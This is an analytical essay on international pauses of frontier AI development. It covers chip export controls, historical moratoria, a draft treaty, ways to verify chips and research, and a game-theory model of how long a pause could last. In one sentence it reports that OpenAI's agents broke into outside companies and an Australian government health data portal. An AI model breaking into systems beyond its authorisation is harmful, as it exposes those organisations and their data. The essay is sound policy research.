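American chips will probably be worth less to China each year, whatever Washington decides to offer. Alibaba says it is training the next version of its Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. American export controls are speeding up this shift. Once Chinese companies can train frontier models without American hardware, the United States will no longer be able to use chips to reward or punish China.

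On balance, the controls probably help as long as China believes it can get them lifted. If Chinese leaders expect America to keep the controls whatever they do, they have no reason to make concessions. Washington could address this by announcing which restrictions it would lift in return for which Chinese steps. So far it has sent mixed signals. According to Head Topics, Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some Nvidia chips, while Trump said of tougher measures that he did not want to "insult China" just before his visit.

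### Earlier cases of stopping first

| Case | Who stopped first | Cost of stopping | Could others check? | Who followed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Soviet Union in March 1958; United States and Britain in October | Low, because each had just finished a series of tests | Yes for large tests, not reliably for small underground ones | All three had stopped by early November 1958; France began testing in 1960 | The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and America followed two weeks later |
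| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | United States | Low, because it had nuclear weapons | No | Most countries, by treaty; the Soviet Union signed and cheated | The 1972 convention is still in force |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | American scientists | Several months' delay to some experiments | Partly, through publications and colleagues | Laboratories in other countries, with no known violations | Scientists agreed on safety rules and resumed |
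| CFC aerosols, 1978–87 | United States, with Sweden close behind | Low, because cheap substitutes existed | Yes | Canada and Norway soon; the European Community only made cuts | The 1987 Montreal Protocol, then a global phase-out |
| Soviet nuclear test halt, 1985–87 | Soviet Union | Almost 19 months without tests | Mostly | Nobody | The Soviet Union resumed in February 1987 |
| Nuclear test halts, 1991–96 | Soviet Union in 1991, then France and the United States in 1992 | Moderate, because weapons designers could rely on old data and computers | Mostly | Britain at once; China in July 1996 | The 1996 test ban treaty, which has never entered into force |

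The two failed Soviet halts most closely match what opponents of a unilateral pause expect. In March 1958 the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing just after completing a large series and just before America was due to begin one. The Americans thought this was a trick and went ahead, and the Soviets resumed that autumn. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev began a much longer halt, which he extended several times, and he let American scientists install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. Better monitoring did not persuade the Reagan administration to stop, and it carried out more than 20 tests during the halt because it wanted to develop new warheads and did not think a ban was in America's interest.

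The nuclear testing moratorium that began in late 1958 lasted almost three years because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all agreed to start negotiating a ban. The United States had offered to stop only if the Soviets did too. But no treaty bound the three countries, and the Soviet Union broke the moratorium with dozens of tests in four months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

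Biological weapons are the worst precedent for expecting other countries to follow the first to stop. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, partly because his advisers thought research into a cheap weapon would mostly help countries that could not afford nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, which has no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the program who later moved to America, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had stopped, although they had.

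The scientists who paused recombinant DNA work had an easier task. They asked for a delay to a few kinds of experiment in a small field where people knew one another, and nobody expected to dominate the world by doing those experiments first. Only about seven months passed between their public letter and the conference at Asilomar, California, where they agreed on how to resume.

The CFC ban succeeded slowly, and America's example mattered less than the trade restrictions and money that came later. In 1978 the American government banned most aerosols that used CFCs, but almost nine years passed before countries signed the Montreal Protocol. By then scientists had found the ozone hole, and DuPont, the largest producer, had come out in favor of international limits. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 its members agreed to create a fund to help poorer ones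 pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991.

Rivals can also follow very quickly. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that America would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from ships. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. They did this without a treaty or inspections. But the Soviet Union was falling apart, and both leaders had a specific, immediate fear of losing control of thousands of small warheads. The weapons they gave up also had little use by then.

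### Do the same conditions apply to AI?

In most cases where other countries followed, they would have gained little by continuing. AI meets this condition least well, because a new model can earn money, help with research and find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. Existing models can do much of this too, but a government that expects the next one to bring a decisive advantage is unlikely to settle for them.

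A rival would also find it hard to confirm that America had stopped. Outsiders can see when companies stop releasing models, but they cannot see training or internal use. mtslive suggests that slowing public releases more than internal progress could help preserve America's lead. Chinese officials would notice this possibility too, and unless Washington let outsiders inspect the halt, they might reasonably conclude, as Alibek's colleagues did, that it was a cover story.

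Fear of an accident could eventually do more than trust to persuade other countries to stop. OpenAI's agents have already broken into outside companies and an Australian government health data portal, and an incident in China might worry its leaders more than anything America did voluntarily. The Chinese Communist Party has obvious reasons to dislike software it cannot control. But fear might only lead it to tighten security while development continued, as American companies largely did in 2026.

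Arranging penalties would be easier than creating shared fear. America and its allies supply most of the best chips and the machines that make them, so they could copy the Montreal Protocol and refuse to trade with countries that kept training frontier models. This would work well against a small country that wanted to host companies escaping a pause elsewhere. It would add less pressure on China, which already faces many of the restrictions and is building its own supply.

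In 1992 Congress banned American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. An AI law could likewise end the pause automatically if a named rival trained a model above a set level. This condition would be harder to apply because seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion but not a training run. A company that wanted to restart would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate what China was doing.

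Timing may be the biggest difference between nuclear testing and AI. China conducted at least seven more nuclear tests after America's last one in September 1992, and stopped only in July 1996, almost four years later. America could wait as long as China took and still keep its advantage, because it had conducted more than 1,000 tests and China fewer than 50. In AI the advantage shrinks every month, and even by the AI Futures Project's estimate, America has only about a year before China draws level.

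If Chinese leaders behaved as they did in the 1990s, they would continue until they had what they needed and then agree to stop. In AI, that could mean waiting until their companies had caught up. A halt might suit them then, because it would no longer keep them in second place and they would have no stronger American models left to copy. But an American president would be under enormous pressure to resume development before China got that far.

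## What must be in place before an international pause?

In a mutual pause, neither country has to stop first and hope the other follows. But each government must know exactly what the other has promised and be able to check compliance, and the two must agree on what to do about countries that refuse to join. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) tried to settle these terms in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a halt that could last for decades, and concede that the political will for one does not exist. A government that wants a much shorter pause would still face most of these problems.

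### The draft treaty

The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to show its code and data to American and Chinese inspectors at the site and get their written approval. Smaller runs would need no approval. Companies could keep running their existing models, but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations.

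These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the maximum, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues set the maximum low partly because training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^24 operations by using only 10^22, which would not require approval.

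The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to train them across many small sites, and better AI chips. Researchers could still work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. In the United States, these restrictions would certainly be challenged in court. The closest precedent is the law on nuclear secrets, which restricts some information even when a private person discovers it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates free speech.

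Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Each country would submit a register of its chips within 120 days, update it every 90 days, and get approval before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data center.

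An appendix to the draft has a separate timetable for finding existing chips, starting with the largest clusters:

| Deadline | Clusters to find | Time the smallest would need for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | More than 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | More than 16 | 2 years |

The first deadline is possible only if governments locate the big data centers before the treaty takes effect. The last deadline contradicts the treaty text, which allows 120 days for every cluster above 16 H100s. Two years seems more realistic, because small clusters are the hardest to find.

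Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips, or the machines that make them, from members. Members could keep using their chips under supervision, which would give other countries a reason to join. If any country seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb the data center. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a non-member would not have made that promise and might have nuclear weapons.

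The draft treaty is weakest at addressing suspicions between the United States and China. Both would be among the first members of an Executive Council that must approve surprise inspections unanimously, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, does not let a country refuse such an inspection, although Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that no member has ever used the procedure. The two governments would also gather their own intelligence and see everything the treaty's technical staff collected, which would probably reassure them more than inspections that either could veto.

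### Reaching the treaty in stages

Scher and colleagues also outline a slower route to the treaty, which they describe as hypothetical:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. They begin tracking chips and developing ways to verify an agreement.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
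3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Countries work on making superintelligence safe and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. They build it once they have solved those problems.

The incident channel that the two countries agreed to in September 2026 belongs to the second stage. It is unfinished, and they have not completed the first stage. The stages have no dates, and development does not have to stop until the fourth. Scher and colleagues themselves argue that a halt becomes harder to verify as chips spread and models improve. If the first three stages took ten years, the treaty might no longer work.

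### Plan A's timetable

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, describes a plan that allows more development before a pause. In Gan's summary of this plan, called Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI is at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also describes an earlier, temporary halt, in which countries declare their computing infrastructure and stop all new training runs before beginning a long negotiation.

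Each government would regulate its own companies, and the other governments would check that it did. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and companies could train models only in audited clusters. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the cost of the initial verification hardware at less than $10 billion. Verification would also add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center, or $10 million to $100 million for one that costs $10 billion.

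Plan A differs most from the MIRI draft on research. It would open research to everyone, whereas the draft would ban much of it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains the appeal of openness: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Open research would also reassure each country about what the other was discovering, but people working on a secret project could read it too.

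Plan A leaves six years between the agreement and the long pause, which is valuable time to develop and test inspections. But inspectors would have a harder job by 2035, because if existing models can do the work of top human researchers, a company can advance AI just by running them. Inspectors would then have to know what existing models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training new ones.

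Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier for this reason. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough that everyday use of them would bring superintelligence much closer. That is less reassuring now that companies use their models for so much AI research.

### How would inspectors check the chips?

A pause agreement needs answers to four questions: whether the declared chips are where their owners say they are, whether those chips are only running existing models, whether researchers are obeying the rules, and whether anyone is hiding more chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) addresses the first two, listing the location of computing power and its division between training and inference among the things that can be verified now or soon.

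Counting chips is the easiest part of verifying a pause. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that many data centers already have security cameras. Inspectors could also examine building designs, as nuclear inspectors do. Future chips might report their own location, which would reduce the need for visits, but today's chips are not secure enough to stop a determined government from faking the reports.

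Inspectors could check what the chips are doing by limiting the connections between them. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while a chatbot needs only to receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently train a large model together. This method needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to a company's code. It would become less effective if developers found better ways to train over slow connections, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on them.

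Another method is to repeat some of the work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes devices on the network cables that record what goes in and out of the chips. Inspectors then rerun random samples of the work on separate computers, which are isolated from outside networks to protect the company's secrets. If the company used the model it declared, the results should match what was recorded.

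Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so even an honest company's results might not match exactly when checked. MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) showed that software can predict and reproduce the rounding. This is progress, but both governments would still need computers they trust to do the checking, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

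A third option is to attach a tamper-proof processor to each chip to monitor what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Nobody has yet shown that such a device could withstand tampering by a government with months of unsupervised access to it.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
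| Chip counts and cameras | Declared chips have not moved | Available now, if inspectors are let in |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Chips are not training a large model | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating samples of work | Chips are running the declared models | Prototypes of some parts |
| Tamper-proof processors | Chips are doing the declared work | Proposal; up to two years to design and test |
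| Secure chips with remote monitoring | Chips are following the rules without constant visits | Proposal; two to five years |
| Interviews and resident auditors | Researchers are obeying the rules | Available now, but untried for this purpose |

Companies have their own reasons to develop some of these methods. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that can prove which model produced a given output. The technology would help a company detect tampering by its own staff, and inspectors could use it too.

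### How would they check the researchers?

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban, and many have precedents in other fields. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since 1978. Chemical weapons inspectors can interview staff at the sites they visit. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

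The researchers who could contribute to frontier AI are few enough to monitor. Scher thinks there are tens of thousands worldwide. But under the MIRI draft, when a researcher is interviewed, an official from their own government might supervise, and few people would reveal a secret state project with that official in the room.

Small experiments are an even bigger problem. Scher cites a study which found that developers came up with about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He considers experiments of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips, which would make them easier to catch.

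A ban could still greatly reduce frontier research, because most companies and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. Interviews will be less useful if AI systems do most of the research by the time a pause begins. People would object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers, but the systems are easier to copy and hide.

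### Chips that nobody declares

Undeclared computing capacity is the main gap in all of these plans. Inspectors can learn a great deal about a data center, but almost nothing if they don't know it exists.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and sales records should lead to many of the others. Nobody has tried such an operation, and the missing 1.5% could matter. For every million H100s in the world, it would be 15,000 chips, which could carry out a run of 10^24 operations in less than a day under the MIRI timetable's assumptions.

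According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, a secret project with smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is probably true while the open projects keep advancing, but during a full pause they would stop, and even a slow secret project might eventually overtake them.

Intelligence agencies would have to do much of the searching, using satellite images, electricity data, sales records and informants. They can start without a treaty. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing.

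Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. If China declared them, it would be admitting that its companies had got around American export controls. Washington might have to promise not to punish the owners, which would be unpopular in Congress but much safer than leaving the chips undeclared.

### The cost of starting unprepared

Under the MIRI draft, a company must switch off its chips if inspectors cannot tell whether it is using them properly. Inspectors then only have to confirm that the chips stay off, which is much easier than working out what running chips are doing. But if governments started a pause before better ways to check how chips are used were ready, they might have to switch off most of the world's AI chips.

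This pause would cost far more than one that stopped only training. People would lose the chatbots and coding assistants they already use, and AI companies would lose most of their income. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, so a one-month shutdown could cost it alone roughly as much as all of Plan A's initial verification hardware. Governments would face heavy pressure to end such a pause quickly, or not start it at all.

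Governments have intermediate options. Inspectors could stay permanently at the largest data centers, and companies could slow the connections between their chips before the agreement began. Governments could also accept weaker evidence for a few months while engineers worked on something better. Governments that distrusted each other more would want to switch off more chips. A domestic pause needs much less preparation, because a government can audit its own companies without giving a rival access.

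Waiting would also give companies time to improve their models and install more chips. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that secure on-chip monitoring was two to five years away. They thought engineers might add it to existing chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. A pause in 2027 would therefore depend mainly on human inspectors, slow connections and switched-off chips. Plan A's 2029 agreement could use better technology, but only if someone pays for its development now. Scher and colleagues based their estimate on a study from about a year earlier and knew of no significant progress since then.

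*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that early research and changes in government policy could reduce both the costs and the security concerns of a later agreement. I think this is the strongest argument for starting immediately. The work would be useful even to governments that don't want a pause, because tracking chips also helps enforce export controls, and many of the same methods would help enforce domestic rules. Preparation would be a mistake only if it became an excuse to delay a pause until every method was perfect.

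### Who would have to sign?

The United States and China would have to sign first, and China has made no public offer to slow its companies. Even if both stopped, Scher and colleagues expect another country would catch up within a couple of years. Taiwan, the Netherlands and other places that make advanced chips or chipmaking machines would also have to take part. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

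Other countries would have little say in the treaty. The United States and China could amend it without anyone else's consent and would decide who joined them on the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' influence to bring in nearly everyone else. That might work with small countries, but France, India and Russia would probably demand a vote before letting foreign inspectors into their data centers.

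Military secrets are a serious obstacle to verifying a pause. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. Satellites can find a large data center but can't show which model it is running. Harack expects particularly severe political resistance to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. The MIRI draft would allow fewer visits and more automated checks at sensitive sites. Some such compromise is unavoidable, even though a rival would most expect cheating at those sites.

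AI companies would worry that inspections could expose their trade secrets. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason, and the United States rejected the proposed inspection agreement in 2001. AI companies would have a stronger case, because an inspector who learned how a frontier model works could help a competitor catch up. Inspectors should therefore see as little as possible beyond what they need to confirm compliance.

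In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 members of the new Senate voted, at least 11 Republicans would have to support the treaty, the same number needed to override a veto. The process can also take five years or more, and AI could change completely in that time. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, the Senate approved it in April 1997, and Congress passed the law applying it to American companies in 1998.

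A president could avoid the treaty vote by making political commitments that are not legally binding, as President Obama did in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. But Trump abandoned that deal in 2018, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for a treaty, or at least a law that the next president could not cancel alone. One advantage of Plan A's date is that a president who takes office in January 2029 could have up to four years to carry out the agreement.

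American negotiators would have their own reasons for doubt. China's leaders could approve an agreement more easily than an American president could, but China has no independent press or courts to expose a violation. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips. Better inspections would help, but neither government could be sure the other's next leader would want to keep the agreement.

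To deal with this, the draft would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and then surrender or disable its AI chips. The United States and Russia both left their 1987 missile treaty without giving up the right to build missiles. A government that had decided to race for superintelligence would be very unlikely to hand over its chips first.

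## How long could an international pause last?

A mutual pause lasts only while both governments would rather keep it than cheat. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades, compared with about one year if America paused alone. Gan is less optimistic. In his main example, a leader and a follower much like America and China can sustain a pause for 18.9 months. After that, the burden of checking on each other outweighs the pause's benefits to them.

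Companies keep adding chips during a pause, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. This is the reason for the figure, and it matters much more than the exact value.

Both countries have good reason to want a pause longer than a year. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race. A 12-month pause with safety research lowers it to 29% if only the leader stops and to 27% if both do, so a mutual pause of that length is hardly better than a unilateral one. But a mutual pause can continue without the follower overtaking the leader, and the risk falls to 7% with a 24-month pause and 2.3% with a 36-month pause. These figures again assume that the first completed takeoff ends the danger from both countries. Without that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a risk of 79%.

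### Why a government might cheat

Gan models the agreement as a game. At a review date, each of two governments either keeps pausing or secretly resumes development (a "breakout"). He assigns a value of 1 to a country's survival and 4 to sole strategic control, which the two countries share equally if both pause or both resume development. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe reduces the value of both survival and control to zero.

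| What happens | Risk of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| This country breaks out and its rival keeps pausing (T) | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| This country pauses and its rival breaks out (S) | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. A country's payoff from racing is 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

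Inspections can change the result if they reveal a breakout early enough for the other country to respond. The leader's response window, the time it has to respond, is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. American officials made a similar point in 1989 about START, the treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, when they treated collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered and responding in time as separate tasks.

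The threat to respond must also be believable. In this example it is, because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

### How much inspection is enough?

Suppose inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m per month. The chance that they find nothing during a response window of w months is e^(−m × w). A country that cheats gets 3.2 if inspectors find nothing in time and 1.0 if they catch it, because both countries then race. It will keep pausing if

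2.5 ≥ e^(−m × w) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−m × w)) × 1.0

This simplifies to e^(−m × w) ≤ 1.5/2.2, so the chance of escaping detection must be no higher than 68%. Taking logarithms gives the lowest inspection rate that deters a breakout:

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w = 0.383/w

The highest rate depends on what the countries will pay. Gan assumes that inspection costs each country 27 × m. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing together, so neither country will agree to a rate above

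m ≤ (C − R)/27 = 1.5/27 = 0.0556

A rate that satisfies both conditions exists only if the response window is at least 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556). With a shorter window, the burden of inspections good enough to deter cheating would exceed the benefit of cooperation.

The pause passes this test comfortably at the start. If the follower needs 12 months to catch up and the leader can restart at once, m must be at least 0.0319. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout and would have a 32% chance of discovering it within those 12 months. That chance is enough to deter a government that stands to lose a pause worth 2.5.

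### Why the response window shrinks

Gan assumes the number of chips doubles every six months, even during the pause, when companies can use the new chips for customers and safety research. After two years there would be 16 times as many chips, and a secret program starting then would do its own research four times as fast as one that began at the start of the pause. It would not copy the leader any faster, so the time it needs to catch up would fall by about half instead of three-quarters.

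| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Lowest inspection rate that deters | Payoff from pausing, after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, each country would do better by racing, which has a payoff of 1.0, than by paying for enough inspection.

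The gap between the two countries' best models never changes, so an intelligence agency that measured only those models would miss the growing danger. It would also need to count chips. Inspectors who could reliably detect a breakout within ten months would be good enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower could catch up before they detected it.

### What would make the agreement last longer?

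Gan recalculated the last supportable month under different assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
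| Copying supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |

Cheaper inspection helps most. If inspection cost half as much, the countries could afford enough of it to deter a breakout even with a window of only 3.45 months. The pause in this example is due to end after 36 months. By month 31.8, a new breakout could not succeed before the leader's scheduled restart, so the agreement would in effect last its full term. If inspection instead cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

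Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. In Gan's simulation, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate. If the agreement requires it to match the leader, the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game, which lowers the risk when both countries pause from 10% to 6.8% and raises the payoff from pausing together from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries are therefore willing to pay more for inspection, and a breakout is slightly less tempting, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

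Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the agreement would still last longer if this added less than 27% to the cost of inspection. That seems achievable if the same inspectors can do both kinds of checks. It would be harder if the countries disagreed about what counts as safety research, which is already a problem for domestic regulators.

A slow restart is expensive, so each country should decide beforehand who could order one and on what evidence.

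The agreement is harder to sustain as the two countries become more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so the agreement never starts at the original inspection cost, though it could at half that cost. If the countries have equally good models, a breakout by either one puts it ahead at once, and no amount of inspection can deter it unless a small lead is useless. For example, if only a 12-month lead would be decisive, the agreement could last 12.4 months.

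### How far to trust these dates

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint, and he says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on those values and on the risks he assumes. In the game, racing carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, which is half the risk in his own simulation.

When he uses the simulation's risks instead, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win than resume racing, and the follower knows this. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the leader's threat to resume believable. In a milder scenario, where an unpaced takeoff in the leading country carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, cooperation is possible only until month 0.1, because the countries gain too little from pausing to justify inspections.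 The agreement therefore works best when governments fear a race but are still willing to return to one.

The inspections are also much weaker than most officials would accept. At the lowest inspection rate that deters cheating, 68% of attempted breakouts would succeed. That deterrence depends on governments weighing the odds as Gan assumes, and a leader who is reckless or more confident in his spies might attempt a breakout anyway. Reducing the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would require an inspection rate of about 0.19 per month, more than three times the highest rate the countries would agree to. Even at that highest rate, about half of breakouts would succeed.

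Gan also counts a breakout as successful once the follower overtakes the paused leader, although in his simulation the leader can still reach the final milestone first. This assumption is reasonable only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

He assumes the follower's own window for answering a breakout by the leader stays at 12 months. If growing compute shortens that window too, the agreement may last only 12.4 months. Even when cooperation is possible, it isn't guaranteed, because both governments will race if each expects the other to.

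The game omits several things that could change the result in either direction. Governments that expect to renew the agreement many times have more to lose by cheating, while false alarms could end a pause that both sides were keeping. The dates are therefore much too uncertain to write into a treaty, but under most changes in the numbers, a pause still becomes harder to keep if chips keep accumulating and inspections do not improve.

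### What happens to the chips if the pause collapses?

The chips would also make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay from the research group Forethought, applies the idea of compute overhang to Plan A, which would hold back software progress from about 2030 while companies kept building data centers. Forethought says total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The extra chips could help with safety research, but they would also let companies advance extremely fast if the agreement broke down.

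By a rough calculation, a takeoff that would take 18 months with the computing power of 2030 would take about three months in 2033 and ten days in 2040. This assumes, as Gan does, that research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so 10,000 times as much computing power makes research 100 times as fast. The real times would probably be longer, because some experiments take time however many chips a company has. But even a few months would leave governments very little time to react.

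An overhang does not necessarily cancel the benefit of a pause. In Gan's simulation, which includes the accumulated chips, the risk still falls sharply as a mutual pause gets longer. That is because he assumes that a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. If safety research went badly, the pause would add chips but do little to reduce the danger.

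The AI Futures Project accepts that unused computing power could cause a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolves. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the project estimates a 48% chance that Plan A would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 6% a year, or roughly even odds of failure between the agreement in 2029 and the planned restart in 2040. The number of chips would peak near the end, when the plan had already been exposed to most of this risk.

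*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* rejects a complete and permanent pause for two reasons. It predicts that such a pause would fall apart within a few years or decades, and it warns that a secret project would have longer to succeed. Both objections also apply to Plan A, though a defender could reply that the open projects would at least keep advancing for part of that time.

### Threatening to destroy the chips

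To address the overhang, the AI Futures Project proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would put data centers where its rival could easily destroy them. Friedman says Plan A would place Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. If either country broke the agreement, the other could destroy many of the chips the cheater needed to race.

This could make a government less tempted to cheat, because it would expect to lose its chips, and make a collapse of the agreement less likely to start a race with enormous computing power. The threat would work only against chips in known places, so it would not stop a secret project that used undeclared ones.

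Friedman argues that vulnerable data centers could make both countries less secure. A country that feared an attack might strike first, or rush to use its chips before it lost them. A false alarm could lead to the destruction of data centers whose owners had done nothing wrong. He contrasts these data centers with nuclear forces built to survive an attack, which give a government time to check a warning before it responds. He also points out that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests and might not want to host another country's hostages.

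Seizure may be the most serious of his objections. America could send troops to a data center in Canada much more easily than China could, and if it captured the chips intact, it would gain computing power by breaking the agreement. Explosives or remote switches inside the buildings could prevent this, but they would increase the risk of accidents and sabotage. Governments might also hesitate to carry out the threat if hospitals, banks and other essential services depended on the data centers.

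A less violent option is to lock the chips. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with a valid license. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an international version in which countries hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop development by withholding them. If an alarm turned out to be false, they could switch the chips back on.

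The locks would have to resist a determined government, and they do not yet. Axios reports that versions exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. China would also have to put the same locks on chips it makes. A country could withhold its key during a trade dispute, even if nobody had broken the agreement. Requiring several countries to withhold their keys together would make this less likely but would also slow the response to real cheating.

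### Making fewer chips

Governments could prevent much of the overhang by limiting chip production. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because computing power grows. If both countries stopped adding chips, the follower's catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause, and deterring it would get no harder. Slower growth in computing power would bring some of this benefit, because the window would shrink more slowly.

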